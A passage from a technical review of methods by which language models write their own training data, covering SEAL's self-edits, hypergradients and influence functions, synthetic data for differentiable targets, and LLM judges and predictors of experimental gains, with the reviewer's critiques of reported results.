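| Passage and self-edits, after two rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helps. The model's self-edits add 6.2 points before any outer-loop training, and two rounds of the outer loop add another 7.3, or about 71 more correct answers out of 974. If the questions are independent, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the 7.3-point gain is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions.

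The comparison with GPT-4.1 is much closer. Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL's self-edits outperform text from this far larger model, but the difference is 0.7 points, or about seven questions, so it would be safer to call it a tie. That is still a good result for a model with seven billion weights, whose self-edits were 6.6 points behind before the outer loop.

When the model trains on all 200 passages together, the improvement from the outer loop falls from 7.3 points to 2.8. Zweiger and colleagues describe the methods' ranking as similar to that in the first test, but GPT-4.1's text drops from second to third place, behind the small model's untrained self-edits. They suggest that the gradients from different passages interfere with one another.

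During training, the outer loop's reward measures how well one self-edit works on its own, whereas in the second test a self-edit has to work alongside 999 others. The single-passage reward is therefore itself a surrogate for accuracy in that test, and the smaller gain suggests that it only partly follows that accuracy.

The reward also doesn't measure what the model forgets. Zweiger and colleagues measured forgetting by giving the model a series of passages, updating it after each one and asking again about all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined with more updates but didn't collapse. They suggest changing the reward to penalise forgetting. Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the inner update that teaches the model a passage in SEAL is supervised fine-tuning.

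### Results on puzzles

SEAL's other experiment uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new input. The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights and no special training on these puzzles. It is fine-tuned on altered copies of the examples, such as rotations or reflections, before attempting the new input.

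The self-edit here specifies the learning rate, the number of epochs, which kinds of altered copies to include, and whether the loss covers all tokens or only output tokens. For each of 11 training puzzles, the model writes 15 such lists of settings and tests each one, for a total of 165 inner updates. A list earns a reward of 1 if the updated model solves the puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues also discard any list that requires more than 375 training steps, so the procedure favours settings that succeed without long training. The outer loop takes two to three hours.

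On eight other puzzles, with five lists for each, the success rate rises from 20 per cent (8 of 40 attempts) before reinforcement learning to 72.5 per cent (29 of 40) afterwards. Without any fine-tuning, the model solves none of the puzzles.

Five attempts at one puzzle are not independent, since an easy puzzle may be solved all five times. The standard error of the final success rate would be about 7 points if all 40 attempts were independent, and about 16 if the five attempts at each puzzle always succeeded or failed together. The improvement of 52.5 points is large compared with either figure.

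What the model learnt is less certain. Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles that this model could solve with good fine-tuning settings, and a single configuration designed by people solves all eight. The model could therefore do well by learning one good list of settings and writing it for every puzzle. They justify their small training set by saying that it is enough to learn a fixed self-edit. A useful comparison would apply the list that worked best on the training puzzles, unchanged, to the test puzzles. If that also reached 72.5 per cent, an ordinary search over settings would have worked as well.

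The filter also limits the result to puzzles of this kind, so the 72.5 per cent success rate on the eight chosen puzzles isn't an estimate of performance on ARC as a whole.

### A better prompt can do as much as the outer loop

In the main passage experiment, the instruction asks for "a list of implications". Zweiger and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning seemed to make the self-edits much longer, at least in one example, and so they tried asking for longer text directly. They also tried asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, or to turn it into questions and answers. With one passage at a time, the accuracies were:

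| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning | After round 1 | After round 2 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | +7.3 |
| Implications, long | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 | +2.5 |
| Implications, very long | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | +7.1 |
| Rewrite | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 | +6.2 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 | +11.4 |

In the second row, changing one word of the prompt to request "a long list" of implications raises accuracy by 9.6 points without reinforcement learning. Two rounds of the outer loop with the original prompt, which took 1,500 inner updates, raised it by 7.3 points. The untrained model with the better prompt also scores higher than GPT-4.1 did with the original one, which suggests that the comparison with GPT-4.1 depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

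ReST-EM improved performance by roughly 6 to 11 points with four prompts, but by only 2.5 points in total with the long list of implications, where the gain after the first round was 3.1 points. Zweiger and colleagues write that the improvement was roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, which is incorrect for the long list.

Length is not the only factor, however. Asking for a very long list works less well than asking for a long one, and the rewriting prompt still gains 6.2 points from the outer loop, reaching the highest accuracy in the table. So reinforcement learning provides a benefit that these prompts alone do not. It also makes the choice of prompt somewhat less important, narrowing the gap between the best and worst prompts from 12.1 points to 8.6.

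The gains come early, and for three of the five prompts the second round changes accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Zweiger and colleagues also report diminishing returns after two rounds with the original prompt, and suggest that the model quickly settles on a style that breaks the passage into simple facts. Pari was more optimistic, telling VentureBeat that gains after so few steps raise the hope of further improvement with more compute. The results by prompt support that hope only weakly, at least for ReST-EM on this task.

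Since the prompt is so important, an obvious next step is to let the model write it. However, ReST-EM could then converge on one kind of prompt even if others were just as good.

Chance alone can produce such a loss of variety. Suppose two equally good prompts each supply half of the self-edits, and each round keeps 50 winners. Chance will typically move each prompt's share by about 7 percentage points in a round. The next round starts from the new share, and nothing pulls it back towards a half. After enough rounds, one prompt will disappear, and a method that learns only from its own successful samples cannot recover it. Selection error makes this worse, because a prompt that wins by luck in one round supplies more of the candidates in the next. A reward for novelty might slow this loss, but the model would then be optimising something other than accuracy.

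### Using separate models to propose and to learn

Zweiger and colleagues point out that SEAL could instead divide the two jobs between a teacher and a student, as Sundaram and colleagues do in SOAR.

Let φ be the teacher's weights and θ the student's. The objective becomes

J(φ) = E[ A(U(θ, z)) ], with z sampled from p(z | C; φ)

The inner update doesn't involve φ, so the score term is the whole gradient and a stop-gradient on the reward removes nothing.

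Separating the teacher from the student also solves the problem of stale results, provided the student always returns to the same starting weights. A self-edit that gave an accuracy of 0.6 last week has the same expected accuracy today, however the teacher has changed. Old results can therefore be kept indefinitely and reused, with the usual reweighting to correct for changes in the teacher. The guarantee for ReST-EM also holds, given enough samples, because the reward for each self-edit is actually fixed. Reusing results is a substantial benefit when each one takes 30 to 45 seconds to obtain.

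These advantages shrink if the student keeps what it learns between rounds, because old results become unreliable each time its starting weights change. A student that never changes avoids this problem, but then the teacher learns only what helps one model at one stage. A list of basic facts about the canal may be ideal for that student but useless for a more knowledgeable one. Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not yet tested whether SEAL's abilities transfer to new domains or model architectures.

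Separating the teacher from the student also makes the results easier to interpret. As SEAL's algorithm is written, the outer loop changes both the model that writes the self-edits and the model that learns from them. Some of the 7.3-point improvement could therefore arise because the learning model now learns more readily from any text, or has picked up relevant facts from the training passages. Giving the trained model's self-edits to the original model would test this. If accuracy still rose by 7.3 points, the improvement would come from the self-edits. With a separate teacher and an unchanged student, every experiment includes this check.

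A different problem arises if the teacher is a stronger model. In SEAL's comparison, GPT-4.1 acts as an untrained teacher, and its text may help partly because it contains knowledge that the small model lacks and that did not come from the passage. SOAR avoids this by starting the teacher and the student as copies of the same model, so any improvement in the student has to come from better use of what the model already knows and of the feedback from its tests.

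Even with separate models, computing the teacher's reward requires an inner update for every self-edit and a set of questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues regard the need for questions as an obstacle to training on ordinary text, which comes without them. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

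## Can the update itself be differentiated if a smooth loss replaces accuracy?

SEAL's reward shows whether a self-edit worked, but not which of its sentences helped. Differentiating through the inner update could show that, provided the final quantity is smooth. Researchers therefore replace accuracy with a held-out loss, F(θ′), the updated model's loss on reference answers that the inner update did not train on, such as the answers to the five canal questions. Every step from the starting weights to F then has a derivative, except the choice of words in the self-edit.

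### What the loss can miss

In the "1869" example, the loss fell while the printed answer stayed the same. Loss can even fall while accuracy gets worse. Suppose there are two questions. On one, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.30, but a wrong answer is still more probable. On the other, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and a wrong answer rises to 0.50. The average loss drops from 2.60 to 1.00, while the number of right answers drops from one to none. Because the loss is logarithmic, it falls sharply when a nearly impossible right answer becomes merely unlikely, even though this doesn't improve accuracy.

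Longer reference answers cause a different problem. Most of the tokens in "The canal opened to shipping in 1869" don't state the date, so a self-edit can lower F by teaching the model the style of the reference answers, without teaching it the date.

*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) partly works around this problem. Its method requires a differentiable quantity, so it measures how each training example affects the loss on whole worked solutions. It also uses the model's test results to separate examples that push the model towards correct solutions from those that push it towards incorrect ones.

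### The derivative of one training step

For an inner update of one gradient step, the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ was I − αH, where α is the step size and H is the Hessian of the self-edit loss L. The chain rule then gives

∇F(θ′) with respect to θ = (I − αH) · g′

where g′ is the ordinary gradient of F at the updated weights. This hypergradient is the path term from earlier, with a loss in place of accuracy. To compute it, one runs the update, takes the gradient of F at the new weights and multiplies it by I − αH.

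The factor I − αH shrinks the gradient for weights along which the inner loss curves sharply, because training pulls those weights towards the same values wherever they started. For example, if a model has two weights, αH is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0, and g′ is (1, 1), then the hypergradient is (0.1, 1).

One can also differentiate with respect to the training data, as long as something about the data is continuous. Multiply the loss on training example i by a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1. In a single step, the example moves the model by −αwᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient, so

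∂F(θ′)/∂wᵢ = −α gᵢ · g′

For the canal passage, this number would indicate whether F would fall if a given sentence in the self-edit counted slightly more. It contains no second derivatives when the inner update is a single step. With several steps, second derivatives appear because each example's contribution passes through the factors I − αH of all the later steps.

### Cheaper versions and their assumptions

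Differentiating through every step is called unrolling. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on selecting demonstrations for training robots, describes the naive method of saving the model after every step and then working backwards. Each copy of a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, so SEAL's 120 or so steps on a dozen sentences would need about 1.7 terabytes. Adapters make the copies smaller. A program can also save fewer copies and recompute the rest, but this takes longer.

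There are three common ways to reduce the cost:

| Method | Memory | Extra computation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | Grows with the number of inner steps | Backward pass through every step, with Hessian-vector products | Every step is smooth and the product of factors does not explode |
| First-order MAML | As in ordinary training | One gradient at θ′ | I − αH is close to I |
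| Truncated unrolling | Grows with the number of steps kept | Backward pass through the last few steps | The effects of earlier steps fade |
| Implicit differentiation | Does not grow with the number of steps | Solving a system of linear equations that contains H | Inner training has converged and H has an inverse |

First-order MAML replaces I − αH with I and applies g′ to the starting weights. In the two-weight example, it gives (1, 1) instead of (0.1, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.77, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For a single step, this shortcut always points downhill if α times the largest curvature is below 1, because I − αH then scales the gradient by different amounts in different directions but never reverses it. Over several steps, the product of the different I − αH matrices can rotate the gradient by more than 90 degrees, so the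 shortcut can point uphill.

Truncated unrolling keeps the exact factors for the last few steps and ignores the rest. Suppose a sentence contributes equally at each of 120 steps. The last 20 steps account for 88 per cent of its total effect if every later step shrinks each contribution to 0.9 of its size, but only 17 per cent if nothing shrinks. Truncating to those 20 steps would give a derivative of zero for a sentence that appeared only in the first 100. Truncation also doesn't work for the starting weights, because their effect has to pass through every step.

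Implicit differentiation ignores the path that training took and looks only at where it ended. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, contrast it with unrolling as the two standard approaches to bilevel problems. Suppose the inner update runs until the gradient of L is zero. If wᵢ then changes slightly, the weights must move so that the gradient stays at zero:

H · (dθ′/dwᵢ) + gᵢ = 0

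which gives

dF/dwᵢ = −g′ · H⁻¹gᵢ

This is an influence function, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how a result would change if one data point counted for less. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that it is meant to approximate the effect of removing the example and retraining, which would take too much compute to measure for every example in a language model's training data. The paper also points out that both assumptions often fail. Networks rarely train to convergence, and their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions. A dozen sentences about a canal will leave the loss flat in most directions of a large model's parameter space, so H has no inverse unless one adds a term such as a small multiple of the identity matrix.

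If training reaches the same final weights from any nearby start, the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ is zero, and the path term vanishes. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² to the inner loss makes the final weights depend on the start, which restores the path term. The derivative is then (I + H/λ)⁻¹, which is close to I when the penalty is strong.

### When the model's own trials are the training data

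Meta-reinforcement learning needs both the path term and the score term. A policy with weights θ makes trial runs τ, and a gradient step on those runs gives new weights θ′. The updated policy then makes new runs τ′ and earns a total reward R′. *Adaptive Constraint Propagation* (2026), for instance, uses MAML so that a policy can adapt to a new language or grammar in five to ten gradient steps.

R′ need not be smooth, because the updated policy samples its actions. The score-function gradient R′∇log p(τ′; θ′) replaces g′. Multiplying it by the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ, while holding the trials τ fixed, gives an estimate of the path term. The score term, R′∇log p(τ; θ), makes the original trials more likely if the policy did well after learning from them. Stadie and colleagues found that MAML omitted this term.

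It is easy to lose the score term by accident. Software usually computes a policy gradient by differentiating R·log p for the sampled trials, with R fixed. Differentiating once gives the right answer on average. MAML differentiates twice, and the software then returns the average of R∇²log p, whereas the true second derivative of the expected reward is

E[ R · (∇²log p + ∇log p ∇log pᵀ) ]

The lost product describes how the weights affect which trials the policy makes. For example, suppose a policy chooses a rewarded action with probability σ(θ). At θ = 0, the second derivative of the expected reward is zero, but the software returns −0.125 on average.

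Stadie and colleagues' correction gives every trial the same credit, R′, even if only one of them was informative. Jonas Rothfuss and colleagues analysed the same omission in 2018 and showed that each trial can be credited separately. If the inner step averages over many trials, the missing product is equivalent to rewarding each trial by the dot product of its own gradient with the gradient of the reward after the update. A trial therefore gets credit to the extent that it pushed the weights in a direction that raises that reward. Credit assigned this way is much less noisy, and the same idea can supply a reward for a self-edit.

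### Scoring training data by gradient alignment

One can go further and skip the inner update altogether. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(θ − αg) ≈ F(θ) − α g · ∇F(θ)

where g is the training gradient. The predicted fall in held-out loss is therefore the step size times the dot product of the training and held-out gradients. If they point in similar directions, the text should help. Scoring a self-edit this way takes one gradient, plus a held-out gradient that all the candidates share.

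*CompassPlay* uses this approach for its coding problems. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which trains language tutors for African languages, calculates the same dot product for its fine-tuning examples, following a 2020 method by Pruthi and colleagues. The dot product was positive for most of the examples.

The prediction is reliable only if the step is small. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, its held-out loss is 2w², and the training gradient is 3. The held-out loss starts at 2 and its gradient is 4, so the predicted fall for a step size α is 12α. At α = 0.1, the predicted fall is 1.2. The weight moves to 0.7 and the loss falls by 1.02, which is fairly close. At α = 0.7, the predicted fall is 8.4, more than four times the initial loss, but the weight overshoots to −1.1 and the loss rises by 0.42.

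The error comes from the next term of the expansion, which is 18α² here. This term grows with the square of the step size, so it rises from 15 per cent of the prediction at a step size of 0.1 to 105 per cent at 0.7. SEAL's inner updates take many steps on the same few sentences, which in total could easily move the weights too far for this approximation.

Using the gradient after the update, g′, would detect the overshoot. At a step size of 0.7, −α g · g′ is +9.24, which correctly indicates that the example is now doing harm. But this derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing the example's weight, which can differ in sign from the effect of including the example. At a step size of 0.5, the example helps a lot, reducing the loss from 2 to 0.5, but the derivative is +3 because a smaller step would have reduced the loss further.

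Gradient scores, like SEAL's rewards, become outdated as the model's weights change. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does not compare influence scores computed at different checkpoints (saved versions of a model), because each score describes a small change around one set of weights. An outer loop that changes θ would therefore need to recompute them.

### Do gradient scores match real training?

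The standard test is to retrain the model on many subsets of the data and compare the results with the scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the linear datamodelling score, which is the correlation between the summed scores of the examples in each subset and the loss after retraining on that subset. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies this test to GPT-2, using a rank correlation and 100 subsets, each a random half of the training text.

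A high correlation on this test would not be enough for choosing self-edits. Rank correlation ignores size, so a method could overstate every effect sevenfold and still score perfectly. Adding up the scores also assumes that examples don't interact. Two sentences that both say the canal opened in 1869 may each be useful alone, but the second adds little once the model has learnt the first. The test also compares large random subsets, whereas an outer loop has to compare a few texts written for the same purpose. Testing one example at a time is harder because, *Under the Influence* warns, the effect of removing a single example is very sensitive to randomness in retraining.

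Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, ran a more demanding test by training a text generator with gradient scores and checking whether its text had the intended effect. Their generator rewrites Wikipedia articles, and a second model, the target, trains on the results. They choose a differentiable property of the trained target, differentiate it with respect to the weight of each training example, and use that derivative as the example's reward. They then train the generator on these rewards with policy gradient, because gradients cannot pass through the text itself.

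The method has a clear advantage over SEAL's when the training set is large, because one run on 1,024 articles gives 1,024 separate rewards, whereas SEAL gets one result from each inner update. Thrush and colleagues also prove that the resulting gradient approximates the generator's true gradient. Their error bound is small when batches are large and the learning rate times the number of steps is small. The target starts from the same weights every time, so the generator's gradient has no path term to omit.

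The method was tested on some strange goals, partly because success would then be unmistakable. In one experiment, the generator had to write articles that would change GPT-2's output weights so that the signs of the changes formed a 21-by-21 QR code. After 200 rounds, each using 98,304 rewritten articles, a phone could scan the code. In another, the goal was to lower the target's loss on text in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator learnt to write in the right language, although its prompt contained only English articles and did not mention translation.

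These results depended on the optimiser used in the inner update. The method worked with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. It failed with plain gradient descent, although Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for each task. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the reward is the dot product of the training and held-out gradients. In the language experiment, they also trained the generator with that reward and then used Adam to train a model on the finished text, but this failed too.

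The effect of an update on held-out loss depends on the optimiser. Suppose a model has two weights, with a training gradient of (10, 0.1) and a held-out gradient of (0.1, −2). Their dot product is 0.8, so plain gradient descent should lower the held-out loss. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, so the relevant product is closer to that of (1, 1) and (0.1, −2), which is −1.9, and the loss should rise. Most language models train with Adam or something similar, so a raw dot product can give the wrong direction for the change in held-out loss.

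The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not cover the successful version, which used Adam. Thrush and colleagues expect a similar bound for Adam but have not proved one. They also compared inner runs of 1, 8 and 96 steps. The goal was a 42-pixel picture of the number 67, and every final test used 96 steps of training. Only the generator trained with 96 steps and Adam produced a perfect picture, and it needed a second attempt with different articles. More inner steps generally helped, but the relationship was weak. That is encouraging for truncated or one-step methods if they model the optimiser correctly.

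### A model that writes its own practice problems

Kaya and Rui, whose differentiation through two inner steps was described earlier, apply a similar method to self-edits in their system, MASS. During training, the model reads a maths problem and writes 12 practice problems with solutions. A small scoring network assigns each practice problem a weight, the model takes two inner steps on the weighted set, and then it attempts the original problem. Differentiating the loss on the original problem through both steps trains the scoring network directly. It also gives each practice problem a reward, which is positive if a higher weight would have lowered the loss.

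On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 43.6 |
| Original model, trained on problems from the MATH dataset before each answer | 41.2 |
| Original model, trained on its own practice problems before each answer | 46.6 |
| Model trained to solve problems with GRPO | 49.1 |
| MASS, loss on reference solutions | 54.1 |
| MASS, loss on the model's own verified solutions | 59.0 |

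The two versions of MASS lower the loss on different solutions. One uses a reference solution, while the other samples six attempts from the updated model, checks them, and uses the correct ones. The second version scores 4.9 points higher without using any reference solutions. One explanation is that the loss on a reference solution penalises the model for solving the problem correctly in different words, whereas the loss on the model's own solutions does not. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the advantage may be partly chance.

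MASS scores 12.4 points more than the original model when it trains on its own practice problems, but some of that gain may not come from better practice problems. The outer loop also trains the model to solve problems directly, and that direct training alone, done with GRPO, raises accuracy by 5.5 points. Kaya and Rui don't report how well the trained model does without its test-time update, so readers can't calculate the gain from the update itself.

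### Comparing an approximate gradient with the exact one

Few studies measure how closely a low-compute approximation matches the exact hypergradient in a language model. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) does so for knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model by directly altering a few weight matrices. The outer loop chooses a target vector, the internal representation that should make the model give the new answer. The inner update calculates changes to several layers that bring the model close to this target while protecting other facts. The proposal here is a vector, not text, so the loss after the edit has an ordinary derivative with respect to it.

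Computing the exact hypergradient requires differentiating through all the edited layers in sequence. MetaKE's proxy uses only the last edited layer, where the update has a simple formula. On 100 edits to GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the cosine between the proxy and exact gradients was positive in 96 cases and above 0.5 in 72. A longer test measured the cosine on 100 separate requests as edits accumulated. The median was 0.664 after 100 edits and 0.635 after 5,000.

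A cosine of 0.664 corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees, so the proxy gradient is far from exact, but a small step along it will still lower the loss. In the 100-edit comparison, one proxy step achieved 85 per cent of the reduction from an exact step. However, Liu and colleagues used the same step size for both gradients without equalising their lengths. For small steps, the ratio of the two reductions is the cosine times the ratio of the gradients' lengths, so 85 per cent suggests that the proxy gradients were longer. Both gradients also include an identical term that keeps the target near its starting point, which may raise the cosine. The result is therefore better evidence that the proxy points in a useful direction than that it closely approximates the exact gradient.

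In an ablation on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, Liu and colleagues found that the derivative through the update helps. With the full method, 96.84 per cent of edits succeeded. When they still simulated the edit but put a stop-gradient on it, success fell to 94.31 per cent, about the same as the 94.27 per cent without any refinement of the target. SEAL can learn with a stop-gradient because sampling self-edits gives it a score term. MetaKE does not sample its target vector, so without the derivative through the update it has no signal for which target would work better.

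MetaKE's inner update solves a least-squares problem, which is much simpler than fine-tuning for 120 steps. MetaKE's cosine similarities show that a crude approximation can work in language models, but they don't estimate how well first-order or truncated gradients would work in SEAL.

### Removing the inner problem altogether

Sometimes the inner problem has a closed-form solution, so there is no training run to differentiate. SAIL, an online alignment method that Ding and colleagues published in 2024, uses such a solution. In online alignment, a model repeatedly writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the better of each pair, and the model learns from these preferences. The bilevel version fits a reward function to the preferences and then finds the best model for that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Changing the model changes its responses, and therefore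 the preferences that determine the reward.

For a given reward r, the best model π satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

where y is a response, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. One can therefore write the reward in terms of the model and substitute it into the preference loss. The result is a single objective:

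S(θ) = E[ log σ( β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ) ]

Here y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one. S no longer involves the inner optimisation, but the model with weights θ writes both responses, so the gradient of S still has two terms, one for how the model ranks the pair and one for which pairs it writes.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, asked whether gradient ascent on S will find its maximum. They could guarantee the necessary shape, strong concavity, only where β times the distance from the starting weights is less than about 0.174. Under their assumptions, the preference probability inside the σ can't exceed 0.59 in this region, so the guarantee holds only while the model's preference between the two responses is still close to even.

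Wu and colleagues fix this by subtracting a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed reference model, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. With a strong enough penalty, the new objective is strongly concave throughout a bounded region, and the number of samples needed to come within ε of its maximum grows roughly as 1/ε. But the maximum of this penalised surrogate may not be the maximum of S. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and only a final linear layer is trained. They report that the penalised version outperforms SAIL on both robot-control and language-model tasks, including with adapters, which the proof does not cover.

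If the inner problem has no convenient solution, a penalty can replace the second derivatives. One minimises F(θ′) plus λ times the amount by which the inner loss exceeds its minimum, so θ′ can leave the inner optimum at a penalty. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach when the inner problem is itself reinforcement learning. Their bound on the number of samples grows as ε⁻³ if the inner problem includes a fixed bonus for randomness, and as ε⁻¹⁰ for the original problem without it, where ε is the squared size of the remaining gradient. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 8 with the bonus and by 1,024 without it. These are worst-case bounds, and the method worked on a small language model that learnt to write cheerful tweets, but the difference shows how much the theory relies on a well-behaved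 inner problem.

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, apply a penalty of this kind to larger language models. One model, the actor, attempts a problem, a critic comments on the attempt, and the actor tries again. The critic is rewarded if the second attempt is correct. On MATH-500 the untrained actor scored 26.2 per cent, GRPO raised this to 36.6, and adding comments from an untrained critic raised it to 39.6. Training both models together gave 46.6 per cent. This two-billion-weight system outperformed a three-billion-weight model trained with GRPO (41.4 per cent). The fairest baseline is the score with the untrained critic, since GRPO alone gives the actor no comments and no second attempt.

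Singh and colleagues describe their method as optimising the critic through the actor's learning, but it never differentiates the actor's update. It doesn't need to, because the actor and the critic maximise the same expected reward. If the actor is already at its optimum for a given critic, a small change in the actor's weights has no first-order effect on that reward, so the path through the actor's learning contributes nothing to the critic's gradient. This argument doesn't apply to self-edits, because the inner update lowers the loss on the self-edit, while the outer loop rewards right answers to the questions. The weights that are best for the inner objective are therefore generally not best for the outer one.

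## Can a judge or a predictor supply the gain without running the update?

SEAL can run every inner update because each takes less than a minute. Lin and colleagues, who train a model to propose changes to other language models' training recipes, can't, because they estimate that computing the rewards for a modest reinforcement learning run would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours. Their estimate is high because it assumes 45 GPU-hours for each of 25,600 training runs, while the runs they carried out averaged about 14. At that rate, the total would still be about 360,000 GPU-hours, or $5 million at their prices.

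A language model can stand in for these runs as a judge or as a predictor. A judge grades a proposal against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A predictor reads the proposal together with records of past experiments and estimates the gain a real run would measure.

### Grading a self-edit by its text

A rubric for the canal passage might award one point if the self-edit gives the date of the opening, another if every sentence makes sense without the passage, and another if nothing contradicts the passage. The total would be the reward, so scoring a self-edit would not require fine-tuning the model or writing questions. In SEAL's passage experiment, GPT-4.1 instead marks the answers the model gives after the inner update.

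It is hard to know in advance what makes a self-edit useful. Among the prompts that Zweiger and colleagues tried, asking for a long list of implications helped, but asking for a very long list worked less well. A judge that preferred longer lists would therefore have pushed the model past the best length.

One can also train a model to write the criteria. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a rubric generator writes criteria for each question, and a small frozen judge uses them to score answers. The generator gets a reward of 1 if its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly and 0 if they don't. The paper reports that a judge with only 0.6 billion weights can provide an effective training signal this way. For self-edits, one could run the inner updates on a few hundred pairs to see which self-edit in each is better, then reward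 criteria that lead the judge to rank that one first.

The quality of the judge still matters. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) compares judge-based GRPO with a method that puts the rubric in a teacher's prompt and needs no judge. The two improved scores by similar amounts, 5.9 and 6.1 points on medical questions and 4.5 and 4.9 on science questions. GRPO did better in some settings with a stronger judge. The judge in these experiments grades answers, and good answers are the goal. A self-edit is useful only through its effect on training, which is harder to judge from the text.

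A judge that reads only the passage and the self-edit also gives the same grade whichever model will train on the text. Its grades therefore don't need to be redone when the model changes, but a list of basic facts scores just as well when the model already knows them all.

### Predicting a result from earlier results

Lin and colleagues call their predictor a research world model. Its prompt describes the model to be trained, the reference recipe and its measured loss, and the proposed changes, and it lists past experiments with their gains. The predictor returns a single estimate of the median gain.

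In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, much the same team (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictors separately. They collected 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 GPU-hours. For five kinds of experiment, they gave Claude Opus 5 some of the records and asked it to predict the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the median gain of the most similar past experiments.

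| Experiment | Gain measured in | Claude without records | Nearest neighbours | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OLMo3 | Loss | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | Loss | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Maths training | Accuracy | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Code training | Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Faster inference | Tokens per second | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

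Records help more than a better model does. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on the OLMo3 experiments, and the worst model with records (0.64) beat the best without them (0.62). More reasoning hardly helped, raising Claude's correlation without records from 0.61 to 0.65. Nearest neighbours beat Claude without records in four of the five rows, and much of the benefit therefore comes from the data.

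The two accuracy rows are the closest to this field's true target, and they have the lowest correlations with records. The predictor had only 34 records to learn from for code, which may partly explain the code result.

Records from other model families are less useful. Across five pretraining settings, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but in two of the settings the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The average for nearest neighbours was only 0.36, and one example shows why. NanoChat, a small open-source model, already uses the Muon optimiser. Nearest neighbours predicted that a variant of Muon would improve NanoChat by 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of loss), because similar changes had mostly helped other models. The change made NanoChat worse by 0.036. Without any records, Claude predicted that it would be worse by 0.035, presumably because it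 took the existing recipe into account.

Even a perfect predictor of this kind would sometimes give the wrong reward, because it estimates the median gain, while the objective is the average gain. If a change gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 5 with probability 0.4, its median gain is +1 but its average gain is −1.4.

Wang and colleagues also describe two systems from other groups, one that predicts which of two candidate programs will perform better before running them and another that compares research ideas by their expected benchmark results. They cite work in the natural sciences, where the SciPredict benchmark showed limits in both the accuracy of such forecasts and the confidence that models attach to them, and in social science, where simulated participants gave predictions that correlated well with real treatment effects but systematically overestimated their size. A predictor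 that overestimated every effect by the same factor could still choose the right experiments, because the ranking would not change.

### Turning predictions into rewards

Lin and colleagues' system, LM2LM, trains Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, to write proposals. GPT-6-sol predicts the gain from each proposal, and a third model turns selected proposals into working code. Each of the 40 training tasks has its own model family, size, training budget and reference recipe. A proposal can change, for example, the architecture or the learning-rate schedule, but not the training data or model size.

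Predicted gains are not comparable across tasks, so Lin and colleagues scale and clip them:

r = clip(ĝ/τ, −6, 6)

Here ĝ is the predicted gain and τ is the task's scale, which is the larger of the standard deviation of three runs of the reference recipe and a measure of how widely the predicted gains vary. The reference runs have a standard deviation of 0.0007 bits per byte in one NanoChat task and 0.0056 in one OLMo task. If τ equals these standard deviations, a predicted gain of 0.0042 gives a reward of 6 in the NanoChat task but only 0.75 in the OLMo task. Clipping stops a few extreme predictions from dominating the training.

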